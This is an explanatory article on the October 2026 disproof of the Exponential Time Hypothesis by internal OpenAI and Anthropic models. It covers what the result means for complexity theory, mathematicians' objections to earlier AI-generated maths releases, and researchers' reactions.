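# Human expertise and collaboration between AI companies and academia after the October 2026 disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

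## What was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and how did AI disprove it?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a conjecture in theoretical computer science about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, proposed it in 1999, and hundreds of papers relied on it over the next 27 years. In October 2026, an AI model at OpenAI and another at Anthropic, two American AI companies, each disproved the hypothesis by finding an algorithm faster than it allowed. Both were internal models, which the companies used themselves but had not released.

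The disproof started an argument among researchers about who should check, explain and take credit for such a result, and what specialists are still needed for once a machine has settled a central question in their field. Following that argument requires knowing what the models disproved and how much of the theory built on the hypothesis also failed.

### 3-SAT and the hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true/false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Take three variables, a, b and c, and four conditions:

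1. a is true, or b is true, or c is true.
2. a is false, or b is false, or c is true.
3. a is false, or b is true, or c is false.
4. a is true, or b is false, or c is false.

One correct part is enough to satisfy a condition, so each condition rules out exactly one of the eight ways to set three variables. The first, for example, rules out making all three false. Four settings remain, such as making a true and the other two false, so the answer is yes. Adding the other four conditions of this kind would rule those out too, and the answer would become no.

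Anyone can do this by hand for three variables, but each additional variable doubles the number of settings to try. With n variables there are $2^n$ settings, or 1,024 for 10 variables and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. The *China Science Daily* reporter 许 (2026) explained in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that the puzzle matters outside theory because many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, can be translated into it.

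One shortcut, which Cook (2026) recalls in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, is an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Its running time grows roughly as $1.618^n$. For 100 variables, that reduces about $10^{30}$ steps to about $10^{21}$, which is still far too many to be practical. Later algorithms lowered the base further, but the growth remained exponential. $1.618^n$ can be written as $2^{0.69n}$, and in every improvement up to 2026 the exponent was still a fixed fraction of $n$.

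ETH was a conjecture based on that experience. It held that there is a fixed c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT on n variables needs time at least $2^{cn}$. If so, people could keep lowering the exponent, but never below cn. To refute the hypothesis, an algorithm has to run faster than $2^{cn}$ for every fixed c greater than 0 once n is large enough. Computer scientists call that subexponential time and write it $2^{o(n)}$, meaning that the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows.

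A stronger conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), concerns k-SAT, the same puzzle with up to k variables in each condition. SETH states that for every ε greater than 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. Loosely, as the conditions get longer, the best possible saving over trying every assignment shrinks to nothing. SETH implies ETH, so a disproof of ETH also disproves SETH. In *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, Alkan (2026) reports that Impagliazzo told the journal *Science* that most researchers had expected the stricter versions to be disproved first.

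### What rested on it

Computer scientists are much better at finding fast algorithms than at proving that none exists. For most problems that look hard, nobody has proved outright that they are hard. Researchers usually rely instead on a conditional lower bound, which is a proof that a problem is hard if an unproved assumption, such as ETH, is true.

The clique problem, for example, starts with a network of points, some of them joined by lines. It asks for the largest clique, which is a group in which every two points are joined, like a set of people who all know one another. To connect it with 3-SAT, we draw one point for each way of satisfying each condition, and join two points if they come from different conditions and do not contradict each other. The four conditions above produce 12 points. Any four points that are all joined to one another give a way of satisfying every condition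 at once, which solves the puzzle. A fast method for finding large cliques would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, so if ETH rules out a fast method for 3-SAT, it also rules out one for cliques.

Some further work keeps the number of conditions proportional to the number of variables. The argument then shows that if ETH is true, clique on a network of n points takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$, that is, at least 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists this bound and several related ones in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One of them is for cliques of a chosen size k. Checking every group of k points takes about $n^k$ steps, and under ETH the exponent for any algorithm must grow at least in proportion to k, so the obvious method is essentially the best.

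Researchers used SETH to extend the same reasoning to problems that computers already solve fairly fast. In the orthogonal vectors problem, the task is to find, among n lists of zeros and ones, two that never have a one in the same place. Comparing all pairs takes about $n^2$ steps. If SETH is true, no algorithm can lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount when the length of the lists grows even slightly faster than log n.

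Such results spread through graph theory, databases, computational biology and computational geometry (Voss, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, 2026). Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis (Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026).

### The new running time

A statement about every possible algorithm falls to a single counterexample, and that is what the two models found. For any fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm takes a k-SAT puzzle with n variables and m conditions and solves it in time

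$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The algorithm in Anthropic's paper has the same exponent for 3-SAT. Both algorithms are deterministic, meaning they make no random choices. Both also count the solutions (four, in the example above), although disproving ETH only required deciding whether one exists. Alkan adds that OpenAI's version needs only a modest amount of memory, polynomial in the size of the puzzle.

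The first factor in the formula grows so slowly beside the second that one can ignore it. What matters is the exponent, and in particular the exponent as a share of n. Exhaustive search has a share of 1, and the 1985 algorithm has a share of 0.69 however large the puzzle. With logarithms to base 2, and with the constant hidden in the O set to 1, the new share is log log n divided by the square root of log n:

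| Variables, n | log n | log log n | √(log n) | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| $2^{64}$ | 64 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| $2^{256}$ | 256 | 8 | 16 | 0.5 |
| $2^{1024}$ | 1,024 | 10 | 32 | 0.31 |
| $2^{4096}$ | 4,096 | 12 | 64 | 0.19 |

From each row to the next, log n quadruples, so the numerator goes up by 2 while the denominator doubles. The share therefore tends to zero, which is enough to make the running time subexponential and ETH false. A larger hidden constant would multiply every entry in the last column and delay the decline, but it could not stop it.

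### Why it has no practical use

The table also shows how slowly the share falls. At $2^{16}$ variables, about 65,000, the formula offers no gain over exhaustive search. The share reaches one half only at $2^{256}$ variables, roughly a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe. These figures overstate the algorithm's advantage because they assume a constant of 1, and the real constant is larger. A constant of 10 moves the break-even point from $2^{16}$ variables to about $10^{6,200}$, and a constant of 12 moves it to about $10^{9,700}$.

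Reports of the disproof give several break-even points, which do not all measure the same thing. Voss, citing Anthropic's own analysis, writes that the company's algorithm overtakes exhaustive search only beyond $10^{10,000}$ variables. Alkan cites outside estimates of about $10^{2,389}$ for OpenAI's algorithm. The slightly weaker bound in OpenAI's computer-checked proof gives very nearly that number if its constant is set to 1 and the logarithms are natural. Logarithms to base 2 would give about $10^{19,700}$, so the estimate depends on the choice of base and should not be given much weight.

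Stefan Szeider of TU Wien made the firmest calculation one day after OpenAI's announcement, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He worked from the parameters in OpenAI's paper and published a short program that anyone can use to reproduce the result. He found that the version of the algorithm that attains the paper's main bound tries every setting on any input with fewer than $2^{131,071}$ variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A simpler version in the body of the paper does the same below $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. OpenAI's method cannot beat exhaustive search on inputs where it runs exhaustive search itself, so its break-even point is no lower than these thresholds.

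No computer can store a formula anywhere near that size. On every input that a computer could hold, OpenAI's algorithm is slower than both the one from 1985 and the programs that engineers use today. It still disproves ETH, because ETH was a statement about what happens as n grows without limit, and it doesn't matter how large n must be before the new algorithm becomes faster.

### What survives

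The theorems in the 800 papers are still correct, because they have the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard", and a statement of that form holds even if ETH is false. But no one can now use them to show that a problem is hard. Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that the failure of ETH and SETH "doesn't mean their implications are false", so researchers need to examine each one separately.

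Some of the hypothesis's implications are also false, including the first clique bound. One can translate clique back into 3-SAT by giving each point a variable for whether it is in the group and adding, for every pair of points without a line between them, the condition that they are not both in it. Further conditions count the chosen points, which requires extra variables in proportion to n. A network of n points thus becomes a 3-SAT puzzle with only a fixed multiple of n variables. The new algorithm solves this puzzle in time $2^{o(n)}$, which contradicts the lower bound of $2^{\Omega(n)}$.

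For cliques of a chosen size k, the method to beat takes about $n^k$ steps. When k is small, that is far fewer than the new algorithm would need, so the translation doesn't help here. The bounds for this problem and for orthogonal vectors have lost their supporting argument, but they may very well still be true.

The faster 3-SAT algorithm does not help with two famous problems. Subset sum asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, and the travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through n cities. Computational Complexity notes that their best algorithms still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps, respectively, because translating the problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables. For example, writing a route as a list of n cities, each numbered in binary, already takes about $n \log n$ variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time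 is about $n \log\log n \sqrt{\log n}$, which is larger than n, so solving the travelling salesman problem through 3-SAT would be slower than using the existing algorithm.

The disproof also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. 许 called the fall of ETH an important step towards an answer, which seems generous. A proof of ETH would have shown that P and NP are different, but its disproof leaves both answers possible. Solving a problem quickly here means solving it in polynomial time, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$, and the new algorithm is much slower than that. Even subexponential algorithms for all the problems in NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm running in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, which Fortnow says the result "doesn't get close to achieving". Voss observes that the result doesn't threaten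 encryption either, since cryptographic systems depend on other problems or on much stronger assumptions.

The algorithm led to at least one new theorem within days. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that it gives a faster way to simulate nondeterministic machines, which are idealised computers that can guess and always guess correctly. According to the bound reproduced in Computational Complexity, an ordinary deterministic machine can simulate T steps of a nondeterministic one in $2^{o(T)}$ steps, at least in the standard theoretical model, the multitape Turing machine.

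### From 16 to 27 October

Novaknown reports that both models found their algorithms on 16 October 2026. The provenance statement of Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, working "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Tokens are the word fragments that a language model writes in, so 14 million of them are roughly ten million words. The phrase "no human input" refers to the discovery of the core algorithm. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the paper's presentation.

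OpenAI dated its manuscript 25 October and published it the next day. Its announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also covered a result on the Kakeya conjecture in mathematics and one in quantum physics. It named outside experts as "shepherds" to organise the study of the new work. Anthropic's paper appeared on Hexagon, an online repository for mathematics, at 05:12 Universal Time on 27 October. It was still the evening of the 26th in California, which probably explains why some news reports put both publications on the same day.

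Each company also supplied a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Mathematicians normally leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. In Lean the author, human or machine, has to spell out every definition and every inference, and a small checking program accepts the file only if each step follows from what came before. A theorem and proof written out in this way are a formalization. The checker's guarantee applies to the theorem as it stands in the file, the formal statement, and a reader must still compare that with the theorem in the paper. (OpenAI's formal statement has a slightly slower running time than its paper, though one that still refutes ETH.)

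Shorter proofs followed quickly. Two computer scientists posted simplified versions within two days of OpenAI's announcement. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released an 18-page paper, which Cook (2026) reported on 28 November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. They call their proof elementary and self-contained, so readers no longer have to start from either company's paper to see why ETH is false.

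## What had mathematicians already objected to in earlier AI releases?

OpenAI had published mathematics from unreleased models at least three times before its paper on ETH. In May 2026 it released a single proof that nine outside mathematicians had examined. In September it released another with a computer check but no named outside reader, and on 6 October it released more than 700 papers at once, most of them without a complete computer check. Mathematicians objected more with each release, and by the time ETH was disproved they had written a list of demands.

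### The unit distance conjecture, May 2026

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n such pairs, because each point has four neighbours at that distance and every pair involves two points. If the grid is shrunk so that five spacings equal one unit, the total rises to about 6n. A step of 3 across and 4 up also has length 5, so each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at unit distance. Longer lengths, chosen in the same way, raise the total to about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for some fixed c greater than 0.

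The extra term in that exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ greater than 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances.

OpenAI released the proof on 20 May with a companion paper of remarks by nine mathematicians, among them Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and Daniel Litt. The nine had verified the argument, according to *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI. Gowers, of the University of Cambridge, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.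 Litt, of the University of Toronto, called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". OpenAI had asked Gowers for commentary and Litt for verification, but neither had an obvious reason to flatter the company, and Litt was also expressing a low opinion of everything that AI had produced before.

The complaints in May were mostly that it was hard to tell what the model itself had contributed. A commenter on Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) pointed out that the published argument was "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized", which left it unclear what the AI had done.

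*But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, raised a different problem. The mathematician Xiao Ma had used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was publicly available, to find the same disproof. Ma told it that a disproof existed, asked for a few profound ideas and then had it develop one of them. Knowing that the conjecture is false is a large hint, since people had believed it for decades. Even so, the essay seems right to conclude that a company presenting a discovery as evidence of a new model's ability should first test whether its older models can make it too.

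Mathematicians also objected to the hype around AI in their field, which the Leiden Declaration criticized in June 2026. Futurism reported that Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who helped draft the declaration, objected to companies training models on mathematicians' work without their consent.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running on an internal model reached a proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and verify a version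 in Lean.

OpenAI told competitors about its work before any other outsiders. It had started the project after hearing a rumour about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and it contacted them on 6 September because it believed they had solved the same problem. They had instead proved a result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI offered to show them its prompts and, later, the proof. Its announcement names no outside mathematician who checked the argument before release.

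Journalists heard about the result on a press call before OpenAI published the proof, according to The Next Web. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the method behind the proof with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Scientific American, "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us." In May, by contrast, leading specialists had written their assessments before the news came out.

Buckmaster released a statement with allegations against OpenAI the day before the announcement. The company wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Ochigame had complained of something similar in June.

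OpenAI offered a Lean file, which anyone could run, in place of outside readers. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Pearl (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that readers who compared the file with the text became concerned that Lean had verified a weaker claim than the one OpenAI had first published.

The complaint probably concerns the difference between describing a breakdown and proving that no smooth solution lasts. OpenAI's announcement describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth external force, forms a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. The description that accompanies the Lean files, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, claims less. Its first theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth starting flow and smooth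 force admit no solution that stays smooth for all time and keeps its kinetic energy bounded. A second theorem covers fluids whose motion repeats at regular intervals in space. As described there, neither theorem mentions a fluid at rest, a vortex or a moment of breakdown.

Pearl reports no correction from OpenAI, but the official wording of the prize problem answers most of the complaint. It has four statements, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them settles the problem. C and D require only a starting flow and a force that admit no lasting smooth solution. This is what the Lean theorems state, so the weaker claim is enough for the prize problem. Standard theory also fills in part of what is missing, because a smooth flow of this kind always continues for at least a short time, so if it cannot stay smooth for ever, it must break down at some finite time. Readers have to rely on the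 written proof for the start from rest and the shape of the vortex.

The claim was also narrower in a second way, which no Lean file could change. A and B, the two positive statements, concern fluids with no external force, whereas C and D allow one. A fluid with no external force might therefore still flow smoothly forever, even though C and D are true. In *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, The Next Web judged that the published material narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

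### The advisory group's protest

By 22 September nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. One of them was Martin Hairer, a professor at EPFL and Imperial College London. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) objected that companies were releasing important results on their own websites, with "abject levels of scholarship" and minimal effort at presentation.

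OpenAI responded to the statement by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company on an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Hairer, the physicist Edward Witten, and Gowers and Wood, who had both contributed to the remarks in May. The members are unpaid, offer advice to any AI company and publish their recommendations, which no company has to follow. In a comment on Hairer's essay, the mathematician Jérôme Buzzi doubted that the group would be useful, since the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards if they had wanted to.

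On 21 September, OpenAI's Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence announced that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Mathematicians did not know what the results were, so anyone working on an open problem had reason to wonder whether a company already had the answer. The group's urgent first task was to work out how OpenAI should release the results. It asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies.

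AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. They opened by objecting that companies were testing advanced problems on models that other scientists could not use. The group wrote "we do not endorse this practice" and asked the companies to stop.

The group's main reason was the scholarly rule that anyone who publishes a mathematical paper should understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. Mathematicians also travel and give talks so that others can question them. A company that prompts a model and publishes the output may have nobody who can do any of this. The group recommended the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks for papers that some mathematician fully understands. For papers that nobody yet understands, it set out detailed conditions and the principle that companies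 should pay for the work of understanding them but not direct it.

Most of the document therefore deals with how to publish results that, in the group's view, companies should not have been producing this way. Focusing on publication was realistic, since OpenAI already had the results and the group also wanted them released as soon as possible. It also let OpenAI adopt much of the advice while declining the first request.

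### The release of 6 October

OpenAI published the results a week later on GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents. News reports and blogs gave different totals, mainly because some counted problems and others counted papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported 722 papers on the first day, which OpenAI had sorted into 372 groups, one for each problem. Pearl later wrote of 377 results, and Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), published on 21 October, mentioned 712 papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers for errors within 24 hours, but that explains only part of the fall from 722, and neither source accounts for the rest or for the five additional results.

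OpenAI had also changed how it produced the papers. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI said each result took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into $100 to $1,000 per result. At that price, a company can produce papers far faster than specialists can read them, and May's arrangement of nine mathematicians for one proof could not have covered 372 problems.

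OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so the question readers had asked about one theorem in September now applied to well over a hundred. Besides the three withdrawals, 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

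Many readers complained about the writing. The advisory group had warned a week earlier against papers "full of wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology", and had asked companies to have a model rewrite each proof in the conventional style before release. Lance Fortnow thought the critics were forgetting how messy human first drafts can be. But OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases, which suggests it knew these papers fell short.

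OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that accompanied the release, said the company had drawn on the group's recommendations. The table compares the main requests with what OpenAI did.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did or promised on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use | Said it would go on testing internal models, and was working to release this one |
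| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub account, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring alternatives hosted by the community |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean files for many, with more to follow |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
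| Fund human study of the results through existing nonprofit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

OpenAI defended further testing on the ground that it helps the company develop tools for scientists. This doesn't meet the objection. The group had complained that only one company could run the model, and a promise to release it without a date left that unchanged. (Capucci (2026), who welcomed the recommendations, took the group to be saying that equal access for all mathematicians would help the field more than such releases.)

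The company did better on disclosing its failures. It reported results on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but people outside the company could compare the rates only because it disclosed the number of attempts.

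### The demands by late October

The advisory group's members did not break with OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that they described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". The day after the release, a separate organisation, the Association for Human Mathematics, accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the group's position, called the publication of over 700 files "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was among those who objected that the association spoke only for its own members, but in *The Mathocalypse* he also wanted the field to press AI companies to behave better (Aaronson, 2026).

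On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications to work out what the profession should do. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the participants called for lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, guided by the mathematical community and with particular attention to students and other trainees. They also wanted connected, curated repositories, and formal libraries built with guidance from subject experts. None of the report's seven top recommendations is for companies to stop testing or for mathematicians to stop cooperating.

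The participants also wanted university departments to change what they reward as the value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts, and to credit people for taking part in large collaborations. Explaining and checking a machine's proof takes months that a young mathematician could spend on a theorem of their own, and few will do it if hiring committees ignore the work.

The two models found their algorithms for 3-SAT six days before the summit opened. OpenAI published its disproof of ETH three days after the summit closed, while the advisory group's first request was still unmet.

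## How did researchers react?

By the time OpenAI and Anthropic disproved ETH, researchers had already been arguing for three weeks about the 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. Those papers covered much of mathematics, including problems from number theory, geometry and group theory. But ETH mattered mostly to theoretical computer scientists, who had used it for decades to argue that problems are hard. So a group theorist's dismay on 7 October is poor evidence of how complexity theorists felt at the end of the month.

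### The disproof of ETH

AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), published four days after the announcements, described scientists' reactions to AI upending their life's work. All three feelings in the title fit what researchers said elsewhere, though shock is the easiest to document.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI and a former vice-president at Microsoft, called the disproof the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years, according to 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). Imperatrice's *La plus grande surprise en 20 ans* (2026), on the French site Numerama, used the remark as its headline. Bubeck works for one of the two companies that announced the disproof, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. Bart Jansen of Eindhoven University of Technology was more worried than impressed. 许 reports that he said such results make you start thinking about the future of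 mathematics, of algorithms and of academia as a whole.

The disproof did not clearly vindicate researchers' judgment, since hundreds of papers had assumed ETH. But most researchers had trusted the stricter versions of the hypothesis less, and those who had doubted SETH, one of these versions, turned out to be right. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to help study the algorithm that refuted their hypothesis.

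Bill Gasarch of the University of Maryland, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, sounds regretful in his posts, though he also makes many jokes. About two years earlier, he had drafted an explanation of why he believed in ETH and two similar conjectures. He did not post it until 1 November, when he included it in Fortnow and Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) with the comment "It's dated, but that's the point."

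The other two conjectures concern problems that computers already solve fairly fast. 3SUM is the problem of finding three of n given integers that add up to zero, which takes about $n^2$ steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about $n^3$ steps. Most researchers believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount. An Anthropic model lowered both in early October, three weeks before ETH was disproved.

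In the old draft, Gasarch gave two reasons for believing that P and NP are different. The first was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. The second, which he found more convincing, was the Cook–Levin theorem. It shows how to translate every problem in NP into SAT, so a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for all of them. For 3SUM, APSP and ETH, he had only the failed attempts and his own opinion. He wished for something like the Cook–Levin theorem to support them but doubted that anyone could find it.

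He had put his finger on the weak point. The three conjectures that fell in October were the ones for which he lacked the better argument, while P versus NP is still open. He now suggests weaker conjectures to replace them:

| Problem | What Gasarch believed | What AI found | His suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | No algorithm gets the exponent below 2 by a fixed amount | $n^{1.9992}$ | No algorithm gets it below 1.5 by a fixed amount |
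| APSP | No algorithm gets the exponent below 3 by a fixed amount | $n^{2.9995}$ | The same with 2.5 |
| 3-SAT | Every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some c greater than 0 | $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ | No algorithm takes only $2^{n^c}$ steps, for some c between 0 and 1 |

The new algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't threaten the last replacement, because its exponent eventually outgrows $n^c$ for every c below 1. But the evidence for all three replacements is again that people have tried and failed to refute them, and that sort of evidence had just misled Gasarch three times in a month. He seems well aware of this, since he says the 3SUM version will do at least until AI produces an algorithm with an exponent of 1.499999.

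In their post, Fortnow and Gasarch also consider the opposite view, that all this is good news. Between 15 and 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM, and each of them now has a faster algorithm too. Gasarch responds "Yeah(?)", and his doubt is reasonable. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring the hidden constants. He took more comfort from the unique games conjecture, which holds that even rough answers to certain puzzles are hard to find. One of OpenAI's papers of 6 October had proved it, so one of his four beliefs was correct.

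Gasarch had also just published *Computational Intractability*, a textbook of more than 500 pages written with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi. It is a guide to proving that problems are hard, and a sequel to Michael Garey and David Johnson's standard 1979 work on the subject. Fortnow called it "badly timed" on Computational Complexity two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 8 November, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) published a comic dialogue about the book, *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel*. In it, Fortnow counts three chapters as obsolete, and Gasarch corrects himself halfway through calling unique games a conjecture.

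An anonymous reader replied that the book just needs a second edition, which seems about right. Even the three chapters contain correct conditional theorems, and the rest covers topics from NP-complete puzzles to video games in which no algorithm can decide whether a player can win.

Fortnow was calmer. He wrote on 28 October that the hypothesis was "toast". A week later, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026), he recalled a dream he had described in 2022 and thought was a long way off, in which an AI system would take one of his papers, fill in the details of the informal proofs and verify them. He wrote that he had failed to imagine that in less than five years models would find the proofs themselves.

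Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for a world that has the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. He thinks we are getting close to it, and struggles to name a practical problem, apart from breaking codes, that still needs P = NP. He doesn't think the disproof of ETH brings Optiland any closer because, in his view, no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that programs for solving SAT already use.

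He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that he still believes settling P versus NP requires new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own". Nineteen days after he wrote this, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded this algebraic counterpart of P versus NP as a warm-up for the real problem. Both proofs show that computing the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

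Scott Aaronson reported the news the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He explained that he doesn't much like alcohol, then asked, "These days, though, can you blame me?" He was responding to a later shock than the disproof of ETH, but the news he reported bears on Fortnow's one remaining prediction. P versus NP is still open and Fortnow may well be right, though there is less reason to be confident of that than there was on 4 November.

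Some readers immediately raised new questions. An anonymous commenter on the Computational Complexity blog suggested the name LNP for the class of problems that can be translated into SAT with only a proportional increase in size. The new algorithm speeds up these problems, but not the travelling salesman problem. If researchers knew which problems belong to the class, they would at least know which of the old lower bounds are affected.

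### What mathematicians feared after 6 October

The blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting reactions to OpenAI's earlier release almost at once, and published them as *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Its hosts invited anyone to email a short response, to get a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling". They posted the first responses on 8 October and kept the page open for another week. They printed each contributor's name without affiliation or career stage, to make clear that everyone was in this together.

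A collection like this is good evidence of what mathematicians were worrying about and hoping for, but not of how common each view was. The contributors volunteered, and people with strong feelings are more likely to do so. They also wrote before anyone could have studied more than a few of the papers. Much of the worry was about young mathematicians, but the collection leaves out contributors' career stages, so readers cannot tell whether the young shared it.

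On the last day of a national holiday in China, Xiaolei Wu woke up to many messages with the list attached. It contained almost all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's field. Wu had used ChatGPT many times to try to solve one of them, which asks whether an infinite group called Thompson's group F has a property called amenability. OpenAI's model had shown that it does not. Wu had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later.

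Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal for his work on phase transitions, said that the release had "annihilated" his research field, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026).

In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton, who cares about at least 13 of the problems on OpenAI's list, explains how answers to a field's main questions could harm it. Mathematicians built up their stock of open problems over decades or even centuries, and they use it to organise their work, measure progress and set long-term goals. On this view, a problem is useful while it remains open, so solving hundreds in one night takes something useful from the field even if every proof is correct. Wilton expected the arrival of AI to be a shock in any case, but thought the release left the community no time to prepare.

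Students may have the most to lose. A doctoral student needs an open problem worth solving that they can finish in a few years, and a model that can settle hundreds of famous problems can presumably settle many of the smaller ones that supervisors assign. Henry Bradford worried most about training the next generation. He wrote that it takes years to become good enough to contribute to mathematics, and that bright young people may no longer have the incentives to put in that effort.

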